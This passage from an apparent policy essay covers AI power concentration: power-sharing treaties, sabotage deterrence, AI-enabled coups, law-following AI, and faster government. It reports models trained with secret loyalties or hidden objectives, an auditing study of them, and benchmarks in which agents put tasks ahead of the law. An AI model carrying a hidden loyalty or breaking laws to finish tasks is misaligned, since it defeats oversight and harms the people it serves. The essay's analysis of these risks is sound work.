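Intelsat's history is also less encouraging than it first appears, because its members all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States gave up influence it expected to lose anyway, whereas a country leading an intelligence explosion would expect its lead to grow. Forethought's draft treaty would replace the interim terms no later than five years after the project achieves AGI. By then, the United States might need its partners far less than when it signed, so allies should settle the permanent terms at the start if they can.

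Intelsat was also an agreement among allies, and it left out the Soviet Union, which launched its own small network in 1971. Under Forethought's plan, China could join later or stay outside. Nonmembers that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a promise to respect their sovereignty, and part of a 10% block of equity. Half of that block would be divided equally among countries and half by population, which would give China about 1% of the project. If a rival values a share at its square root, it accepts 1% only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 10%. China could buy more shares, but the free portion looks far too small to secure its agreement, which matters most.

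Parikh argues in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* that a joint project also needs AI to advance at the right speed. Progress must be fast enough to keep the project ahead of outsiders, but not so fast that a member with access to the models gets a good opportunity to seize the project. In addition, no uncooperative country can have a large lead. A joint project is therefore more promising under steady or fast growth than in an intelligence explosion.

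### Deals between enemies

The United States once offered to give up a decisive weapon that only it possessed. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

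The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and inspections later. The American plan would have required it to open its territory and stop its own program while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before it could check anything. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

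The plan failed partly because it came after one side already had the weapon. The Soviet leadership also expected to have its own soon, so it had little reason to accept permanent inferiority. An AI agreement would need both sides to give something up at each step, so that neither is ever exposed for long. It would be easier to arrange before either side has anything comparable to the bomb.

Civil wars offer more cases, because their settlements often divide power between armies that have just fought each other. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that between 1940 and 1990, negotiations ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. She attributes the difference to a commitment problem. The sides in a civil war have to disarm under a single government, and whichever disarms first is at the other's mercy. Settlements usually needed an outside power willing to protect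 both sides while they disarmed.

Later research examined which settlement terms were associated with lasting peace. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998, and found that peace lasted longer when the parties shared several kinds of power, including control of the army, territory and the economy. Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson examined agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that peace was more likely to last when the parties carried out military and territorial provisions, while giving them seats in government made no clear difference. This may partly reflect that groups already ready for peace are the most willing to make major concessions. But it also fits the logic of commitment, because a group that keeps some of its soldiers or land can still resist if the other side breaks its word, while a group that holds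 only cabinet seats can be dismissed from them.

Rwanda's government and rebels signed a generous agreement in August 1993 to share power in the cabinet and the army. Extremists on the government's side, who would have lost power under it, began a genocide the following April, and the UN withdrew most of its small peacekeeping force. South Africa's negotiators had more success. Before the election of April 1994, they guaranteed cabinet posts to any party that won at least 5% of the seats. The National Party, which had ruled under apartheid, won about 20% of the vote and joined Nelson Mandela's government. It left in 1996, and the permanent constitution dropped the guarantee but kept the protections for property and individual rights. The party had negotiated while it still controlled the state and the army, and the winners needed its cooperation to govern.

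No other country or organization is strong enough to enforce a deal against the United States or China. The two countries would have to rely on what South Africa's parties had, a period in which each could still seriously harm the other.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would come before any country had won.

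In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) start from the commitment problem, arguing that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. They conclude that states should instead rely on their ability to disrupt each other's AI projects. These projects are vulnerable because frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, company security is often poor, and the supply of chips is fragile. A worried state could begin with mild interference and escalate in steps to severe attacks, giving its rival a chance to stop at each step. The clearest red line would be AI research that runs without people.

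Deterrence could also make a sharing deal possible. If the threat of sabotage lowered the leading overconfident rival's estimate of its chances from 90% to 70%, while the other's stayed at 50%, the leader would accept a 49% share instead of 81%, leaving 26% to bargain over. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly see threats as a way to get states to accept inspections and enforceable agreements that they would otherwise have little reason to accept.

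Critics doubt that the threats would work. *Refining MAIM*, part of a MIRI series of individual authors' views, objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a country crosses the line. Sabotage might also only delay a project, which may not deter a government that believes its survival depends on winning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, but both continued their projects.

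The essay also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat does not need a precise red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to war, and nobody has tested the limit. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. But in the worked example of an intelligence explosion, a spy agency that took a year to notice would have only about five months left, before the pace reached tenfold, to persuade its government to attack a nuclear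 power.

The objection about delay is weaker if the aim is a deal, because even a few months' delay can cost a leader its advantage when its lead is only 6 to 12 months. The danger of miscalculation is more serious. A state could mistake an ordinary data center for a forbidden project, or its rival could mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Deterrence also stops working once the leader can protect itself, so a country forced to sign a deal could not be forced to honor it after winning.

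### What governments could sign now

A public promise is the quickest step. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that countries promise early not to use powerful AI to violate others' sovereignty, whether by force or by subtler means such as superhuman persuasion. They could also promise other countries a say in the most important decisions about AI. The paper lists this idea under "Dubiously enforceable promises," but an act of Congress containing the promises would at least make the United States more likely to keep them. Officials who later had to honor the act would also know about it, unlike the secret Hyde Park agreement.

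The same list includes a norm that no country should start an intelligence explosion alone unless another has already begun one or most other nations agree. This would give governments grounds to object before anyone had won. But the norm would be hard to apply for the same reason that MAIM's red line is, and a government that wanted to race could claim that its rival had started first.

A president could make such a declaration within weeks. An interim agreement among a few allies could take about two years, judging by Intelsat. A formal American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could withdraw from it just as easily, so it is a poor guarantee for a rival.

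Physical guarantees, such as new chip factories, take the longest to put in place. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory in May 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024, about four and a half years later. If AI advanced at three times today's pace, it would make more than 13 years of progress, at the current rate, in that time. Governments would do better to use existing factories and data centers as leverage than to wait for new ones.

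No government has publicly offered a rival a guaranteed share of what it might gain from AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and presents itself as willing to share the technology with poorer countries, but the proposal did not commit China to sharing power if it won. The proposed incident hotline between the United States and China would not settle what either would owe the other. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins" comes close to rejecting power-sharing altogether.

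Private companies build the leading American AI systems, so the US government would need laws or contracts before it could promise a share of the companies' profits or computing power. Adversaries may not distinguish between these companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

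### The five questions applied

| Question | Public promise of restraint | Joint project among allies | Binding deal between rivals | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Weeks for a declaration, months or more for a law | About two years for interim terms, longer for new data centers | Probably years | Threats can begin at once, but reliable monitoring takes much longer |
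| Who must agree | The president, or Congress as well for a law | The United States, a few allies and the AI companies | The United States and China, with two-thirds of senators voting for a treaty | Nobody, though agreed red lines make it safer |
| When the chance expires | Once the leader no longer needs anyone's trust | Once the leader has enough chips to go on without allies | Once both sides know who will win | Once the leader can protect its systems |
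| If AI advances faster | Rivals believe the promise less | One member may be able to seize the project | There is less to bargain over, and less time | Rivals have less time to notice and respond |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, which is its main weakness | Yes, if the members agree to interim terms | Only with difficulty, by design | They can withdraw a threat but not an attack |

All four become less reliable as AI speeds up, because each depends on the leader still having something to fear or gain from others. A waiting period for new models would help keep a power-sharing deal possible for longer.

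Governments can influence the deadline for a power-sharing deal even if they are not ready to negotiate. The United States has spent heavily since 2022 on bringing chip production home, which protects its chip supply from a war over Taiwan. This also reduces what Taiwan and other allies could withhold if an American project shut them out. Allies that want a guaranteed share should ask for it while the United States still depends on their factories.

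## Which checks on power at home have to come first?

Leaders depend on people at home as well as on allies abroad, and AI could reduce both kinds of dependence. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, 190 legislators who had got into the building voted to end it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

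Machines would not hold back like this unless someone designed them to. Suppose an illegal plan needs many helpers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none does is about 60% with 10 helpers, 8% with 50 and less than 1% with 100. Real plotters choose loyal helpers, and people take cues from one another, so the true odds would differ. But copies of a single AI model would probably respond to an order in much the same way, so ten thousand of them might be no more likely to expose the plan than one.

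### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a few people take over a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden while the army adopted the model and the model helped train its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

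History supports the claim that people who seize power need many others to cooperate. But nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and the paper assumes that future systems will be able to do the work of soldiers and officials. Experimental evidence makes secret loyalties in AI systems plausible. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could not inspect the model's weights or training data, failed. The experiment does not show that a secret loyalty could survive years of military testing and then enable a coup.

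A less dramatic but better supported danger is that AI could strengthen American presidents at the expense of Congress and the courts even if nobody plots anything. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that this is likely in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. Federal employees can refuse illegal orders, and the law protects their jobs if they do. They also expose abuses, such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI systems built to keep government secrets would not report abuses by default. They could also finish an illegal operation before a court had time to stop it, or act online without revealing that they worked for the government. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein says that none of this requires superintelligence, because it builds on existing presidential powers and on tools that are available now or soon will be.

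### Why these limits have early deadlines

People accept limits on power more readily before they know who will hold it. Congress could therefore exempt the current president from new limits on AI, as the 22nd Amendment exempted Harry Truman, the sitting president, from its two-term limit. If the new limits took effect when Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, they would bind a president nobody can yet name, so both parties would have reason to want them.

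But the delay might defeat the limit's purpose. If companies fully automate AI research in 2027, as Wiblin thinks possible, the officials who decide how to use the resulting systems will mostly be people already in office or elected in November 2026. A limit that exempts the incumbent is easier to pass, but it would not apply during that period.

The other deadline depends on staffing. An agency that has replaced most of its lawyers, analysts and guards with AI cannot quickly hire them back if the AI turns out to obey illegal orders. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Governments therefore need to limit their own AI before it replaces people who might refuse such orders, even if the systems seem harmless then.

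### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would do too much harm to the person it serves. They want the law to require agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in government jobs where lawbreaking could threaten life or liberty.

Their example is a prisoner who will lose his sight without daily medicine. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note stopping the treatment. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The system is not a person under that law, the state is immune in this example, and the medical staff acted on a forged note. Punishment does not work on such a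 system, so it has to be designed to obey the law.

A government could test how well each AI agent follows the law before using it, and reject any that scored too low. Congress could also let victims sue the government for an agent's illegal acts, and courts could treat orders as void if they came from agents willing to break the law for the people they serve. *Law-Following AI* favors testing beforehand for the most sensitive government work, because victims may never discover what an agent did and officials are often immune from lawsuits.

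Agents do not reliably follow the law by default. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents, including ones built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on websites whose rules prohibited automated copying. Under neutral instructions, the agents complied less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also found that agents tended to put the task ahead of the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that agents did not reliably act legally when given harmless requests, although it did not test tasks with several steps. These results show that a model that can understand a law will not necessarily obey it. However, the models in *ScrapeBench* are no longer the best available, copying a website is very different from arresting a legislator, and none of these tests was designed to measure whether an agent would refuse a determined official.

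An AI agent also needs a way to decide what the law requires. It could predict how a court would rule, provided it ignored the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But many rules that bind the president's staff never reach a court. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unsettled whether Congress could require agents to disregard a bad one. Judges could also gain too much power if one ruling immediately changed the behavior of every government AI agent. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

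Research on law-following AI is at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes an August 2025 meeting where more than forty scholars were still working on a research agenda. A reliable test of whether an AI system obeys the law in general is probably years away. Agencies could start much sooner with a short list of orders that every AI agent must refuse, such as orders to falsify votes, detain legislators or defy a court.

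### Published rules for government AI

Citizens cannot object to an AI system's instructions if they have never seen them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish information such as model specs, which describe how a system should behave and whose instructions it should prioritize. Publication takes months at most. For secret systems, agencies could show the rules to congressional committees instead.

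A published document is useful only if it matches the system in use. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission and bypassed its review process. It then began publishing the instructions. Users noticed the change because it was crude, and would probably have missed a subtle one. Independent auditors would have to compare the published rules with the running system, and inspect the weights and training data for undisclosed loyalties.

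Some limits on how governments use AI depend on contracts. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic arose because the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal is a useful check, but a government can switch to a supplier that imposes fewer restrictions, whereas a law would apply to all suppliers.

### Access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties

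Checks between branches of government depend on no branch being able to vastly outthink the others. If the president's staff had the best AI and Congress had only ordinary office software, congressional committees could not follow what agencies were doing. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the other branches. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* also raises the possibility of government systems that automatically comply with subpoenas and court orders, and of AI auditors that inspect secret systems without revealing their contents.

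Amodei wants the same principle to protect individuals, so that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a fine, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government was allowed to use in that case. Opposition parties need access too, since they have the most reason to look for abuses. Britain has paid for opposition parties' work in Parliament since 1975 and could pay for their AI the same way.

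Each chamber of Congress could buy commercial AI tools within weeks, but secure systems for classified material, and staff who know how to use them, would probably take a year or more. Courts would also have trouble keeping up, because even a judge with excellent AI has to hear both sides. Congress could require a waiting period before government agents take irreversible actions, with an exception for immediate threats to life.

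**Wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities.** A model that helps an opposition party check a budget might also help a terrorist design a virus. This is a good reason not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, but the institutions that check the government don't need them. Courts and committees could use the systems through secure connections that record every request, and a person contesting a fine needs only a model's legal skills. The problem is harder when the government has used AI hacking tools to investigate a defendant. A security-cleared expert could examine the evidence on the defendant's behalf, which would be much safer than giving the defendant equal access, though it would provide less.

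Officials should not be free to choose who gets access, since they could favor their allies. A law could name the institutions entitled to access, including the opposition, and require companies to give them new models on the same day the president's staff gets them.

### Accountability rules for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons that need no soldiers would remove the check that worked in Seoul. Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee these weapons and the systems that coordinate them. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognize and obey legitimate oversight. He would also ban all use of the weapons at home, including by police.

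American law already restricts the use of troops at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the army from most police work, but the Insurrection Act lets a president make exceptions. A Defense Department directive revised in January 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it gave courts no role, and the department can change it without Congress.

The military objection to an off switch is serious, because an enemy might trigger it and commanders could not wait for a judge during a missile attack. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people at home avoids most of this problem, since the military could still use them against foreign forces. The ban would need an exception for defenses that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Cyber operations would be harder to classify, because an attack on a foreign network can run through American computers.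 For weapons used abroad, training them to refuse clearly illegal orders is more practical than letting a court stop them during a battle.

A ban on autonomous weapons is easiest to pass before police forces and manufacturers depend on them. In late 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. States and cities could ban autonomous weapons for their own police without waiting for Congress.

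### Protection for people who speak out

Protecting whistleblowers is the easiest check to introduce, and California's SB 53 already protects some of them. But the law mainly covers catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovered that a colleague had given a model a secret loyalty might not qualify for protection until the model had done serious harm. Legislators could fix this by also protecting people who report secret loyalties or illegal attempts to seize power.

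The protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people see it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* examines whether government AI could itself report abuses to Congress. That would expose some of the abuses that people no longer see, but a system that mistook a lawful secret operation for an abuse could reveal it. To reduce that risk, reports could go to only a few cleared members of both parties, who would check them before doing anything else.

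### Control inside AI companies

AI companies have the strongest systems before any government does, so a few executives could be the first to have sole access to them. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 describes one attempt to divide control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust's special share carries no right to profits. The trustees can replace directors but cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

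Anthropic's seven founders have a joint holding company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined on those matters.

The trust's majority is also weaker than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, while shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. On this account, neither side can fill a majority of the seats without the other. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president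 and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent members, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Formal power may also fail in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI could not operate without them. Once AI does most of a company's research, staff will be less able to reverse a board's decision, but also less able to resist a chief executive who abuses his position.

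Control over a company's board does not determine who can use its best model from day to day, or for what purpose. Companies could record all internal use, require two people to approve sensitive instructions and limit how much computing power any one person can direct. Embedded evaluators could check the records and look for secret loyalties. These controls take weeks or months to introduce, which is faster than board reform. For example, when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began in 2023, it could choose one of the company's five directors, and this number was to rise to three over time or as the company raised money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

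### The five questions applied

| Measure | Time to set up | Who must agree | When the chance expires | If AI advances faster | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI in government | Months for a short list of forbidden orders, probably years for a reliable general test | The agencies, or Congress and the president for a law | Once AI has replaced the staff who could refuse | It works only if tests keep up | Yes, by a new law or contract |
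| Published rules for government AI | Months | The agencies, or Congress and the president | Once officials rely on systems that no outsider can inspect | Agencies must publish and auditors must check more often | Yes, at once |
| Access for other branches and parties | Weeks for commercial tools, a year or more for secure ones | Legislatures, courts and suppliers | Once the executive is too far ahead to be checked | Access to old models loses its value | Yes, which makes it fragile |
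| Ban on autonomous weapons at home | Months for a city or state, months or years for Congress | The legislature and the executive | Once a leader has such a force | It still applies, whatever the weapons can do | Yes, by a new law |
| Whistleblower protection | About a year for a state law | The legislature and the executive | Once few people see what the systems do | There are fewer people to protect | Yes, but not for someone already exposed |
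| Controls inside companies | Weeks for records and approvals, years for board reform | The company, or a legislature | Once its leaders no longer need staff or outsiders | Automatic records keep up, but board meetings do not | Yes, by the company unless a law requires them |

Controls inside companies and protection for their staff should come first, because the danger of sole access will probably arise in companies while government agencies, which adopt software slowly, still rely mostly on people. States can require these controls and protections without Trump's signature. A ban on autonomous weapons at home should come next, while no leader has a force of them to lose. There is more time to develop tests for law-following AI because agencies are slow to adopt it. But agencies are already signing contracts for AI, and those contracts should let the government's auditors inspect the models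 and reject any that fail later tests.

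## Can institutions be made faster, and can AI help?

AI could let governments respond faster by helping officials, though replacing them could weaken checks on power. How much faster depends on which steps of a decision take the most time. Most public decisions go through six steps: noticing a problem, analyzing it, drafting a response, consulting the people it affects, deciding, and carrying out the decision. AI can already do the reading and writing that make up most of the early steps, but the later steps depend more on consent, waiting periods and physical work.

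### What AI can shorten

AI can help officials notice problems that leave digital traces. In a British trial called Project Dromos, AI tools found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 government departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones. But searching faster does not help with records an agency cannot see, such as those of an AI company's internal research.

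The largest trials of AI for analysis tested general office assistants. More than 20,000 British civil servants used AI for three months to draft documents, summarize meetings and manage records. Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or roughly 6% of their working time. Users estimated these savings themselves, and saved minutes do not always lead to more or better work. When the Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 1,000 staff, most saved time, especially on writing, but some tasks took longer. The department found no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Today's AI agents can complete whole tasks alone, so these trials probably understate what is possible now.

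In principle, AI can shorten drafting even more. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a staff demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the regulatory text. Staff objected that mistakes in transportation rules could injure or kill people.

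Rules also have to survive lawsuits, and former federal officials warn that courts may overturn those that agencies write with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had hoped to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The large number of drafts it expected in the fall of 2025 did not arrive on time, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

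The best evidence of large savings comes from public consultations. Consult, a British government AI tool, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Doing such work by hand takes months and costs up to £100,000, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

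The government compared Consult's sorting with that of two groups of experts, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is a perfect match. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This second comparison favors Consult because it counts a match with either group.

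People still need time to read a proposal and reply to it. AI also makes comments easier to write, so agencies may receive far more of them. Even before modern chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet rules were fake.

AI can prepare decisions for institutions, but the institutions still have to approve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that negotiate using their governments' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. Such delegates might find a deal that human diplomats would miss, but both governments would still have to accept it. Similarly, a bill that AI wrote in an hour would need as many votes to pass Congress as any other bill.

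When agencies carry out a decision, AI helps most with software and paperwork. British government programmers saved an average of 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, according to GDS's *AI coding assistant trial*, which covered 2,500 licenses. In Hong Kong, AI and redesigned procedures have cut some tasks from several days to hours, according to The Standard's *Govt task force rolling out 30 AI projects to streamline public services*. But agencies still have to hire and train inspectors, and companies have to build whatever a rule requires.

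### A rule in 900 days

Suppose an agency writes a rule requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their most capable models. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the total of 900 days is well below the four years an average US federal rule takes. The steps that AI cannot shorten include 60 days for public comments, 100 days for officials and the White House to review and approve the rule, and 190 days for hiring inspectors and setting up secure test sites. The last column assumes AI makes all the other work ten times faster.

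| Step | Days now | Days AI cannot shorten | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| Analyzing | 180 | 20 | 36 |
| Drafting | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| Consulting | 150 | 60 | 69 |
| Deciding | 120 | 100 | 102 |
| Carrying out | 270 | 190 | 198 |
| Total | 900 | 400 | 450 |

If AI makes the work it can help with ten times faster, the total time halves, but even infinitely fast AI would save only another 50 days. The tenfold assumption is also generous. If AI saved only 6% of the time on that work, as in the British office trial, the rule would take effect one month sooner.

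The agency now takes 900 days, or about two and a half years. If it halved that time but AI progress became three times as fast, the agency would still fall further behind, because AI would advance as much in 450 days as it now does in about 3.7 years.

The agency could save more time by changing the steps that AI cannot speed up. If it already employed trained inspectors, it might save 130 days, more than twice what it would save with infinitely fast AI. If it had to hire inspectors, it could start hiring during the comment period. In an emergency, US law lets agencies skip advance public comment for "good cause," though a court can strike down the rule if it disagrees that the agency had good cause.

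Two McKinsey consultants similarly argue in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase* that adding AI to an inefficient process only speeds up the inefficiency. In their example, an agency could save some time by automating each of the ten steps in a benefits claim, or it could redesign the process so that AI handles routine claims in one pass and caseworkers concentrate on the unusual ones.

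Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that agencies may use AI to produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions unless someone holds them accountable for results.

### Why governments adopt AI slowly

US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Adoption has still been slow, since nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were pilots or not yet in use. It has not been especially careful either. Agencies have to document how they manage the risks of AI that strongly influences important decisions, such as those about benefits or policing, but some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of such systems already in use.

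*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) attributes governments' slow adoption of AI to scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing, old computer systems, security needs and burdensome legal requirements. Officials also risk blame if a new tool fails and gain little if it works. If AI progress accelerates, a government that always adopts AI a year late will fall further and further behind in capability.

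The US Senate has several of these problems. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate staff could use three chat assistants but no AI agents, even though agents were central to the debate about regulation. Officials were vetting more advanced tools but gave no date for approving them. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, accepts that such tools could leak Senate data, but says the sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, has an incentive to block most things to avoid blame. He thinks Senate leaders could speed up approval by asking for it.

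Secrecy rules can add years. *From Redbox to Assist* (Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that Britain's trade department spent two years adapting an AI assistant for staff who handle sensitive documents. Even for public documents, testing takes time. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) describes a tool for analyzing responses to local planning consultations that went through 18 months of development and testing before five more authorities tried it. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, those 18 months would bring as much progress as 15 years at the current pace. Agencies therefore need systems that let them replace the underlying model without repeating the whole approval process.

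Budgets are another obstacle. US agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Brookings notes that special innovation funds are more flexible, but that agencies have complained that applying for them is difficult.

Vaintrob warns that if agencies are slow to adopt AI now, a crisis could later push them to automate quickly, with less time for testing and less bargaining power with the few companies that supply the best AI. To avoid this, agencies could speed up adoption now by accepting one another's security approvals and applying lighter rules to low-risk uses.

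### Reforms that need no AI

Governments can also shorten the steps that depend on people. The table gives one precedent for each of four reforms.

| Reform | Start | First result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hiring: US drive to recruit AI specialists | Executive order, October 2023 | About 250 recruits expected by summer 2024 | Under a year |
| Technical pay: special system for US cybersecurity staff | Congress authorizes it, December 2014 | Department of Homeland Security launches it, November 2021 | Almost 7 years |
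| Standing expert body: UK AI Safety Institute | Government announces its forerunner, April 2023 | First published results of model tests, May 2024 | 13 months |
| New agency: US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | President Obama signs the law, July 2010 | Opens in July 2011, first enforcement action in July 2012 | 1 to 2 years |

The hiring drive worked for a while. Federal job listings that asked for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, and a third of these listings used faster hiring procedures, about twice the share for other technical jobs. Then the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025. Brookings thinks many recent AI recruits may have lost their jobs because staff on probation are easier to dismiss. It counted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. The administration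 has since created the US Tech Force, which brings in specialists from industry and elsewhere for two years. That is long enough to build a tool, but agencies also need staff who stay longer to deal with later failures.

Pay is harder to change. The standard federal scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, far less than AI companies pay experienced researchers. Congress has let some financial regulators pay more, and it could do the same for an AI agency in the law that creates it. That law should also set a deadline for putting the higher pay into effect, because the cybersecurity system was delayed for seven years after Congress agreed to higher pay.

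Britain and the United States already have standing expert bodies. The US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023, published its first test of an unreleased model a year later, together with its British counterpart. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies started quickly because they needed no new law and relied on companies' cooperation. But a body that exists only by executive decision is easy to weaken, and it cannot force companies to let it test their models.

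Congress has not created a separate agency to regulate frontier AI. Even if it did, the agency might not have all its powers when it opened. Senators refused to confirm a director for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so it lacked some of its powers until President Obama appointed one without Senate approval in January 2012. The Department of Homeland Security opened faster, about two months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. Congress could likewise save time by giving new powers to the center that already tests AI models.

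### Leaving problems to better AI

If AI will soon be far better than people at designing laws and institutions, doing much of this work now might be a waste. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets out this argument before answering it. According to the argument, a superintelligence that is not aligned with human aims would take over and make other preparations useless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people could. People should therefore, on this view, work on alignment and leave everything else until later.

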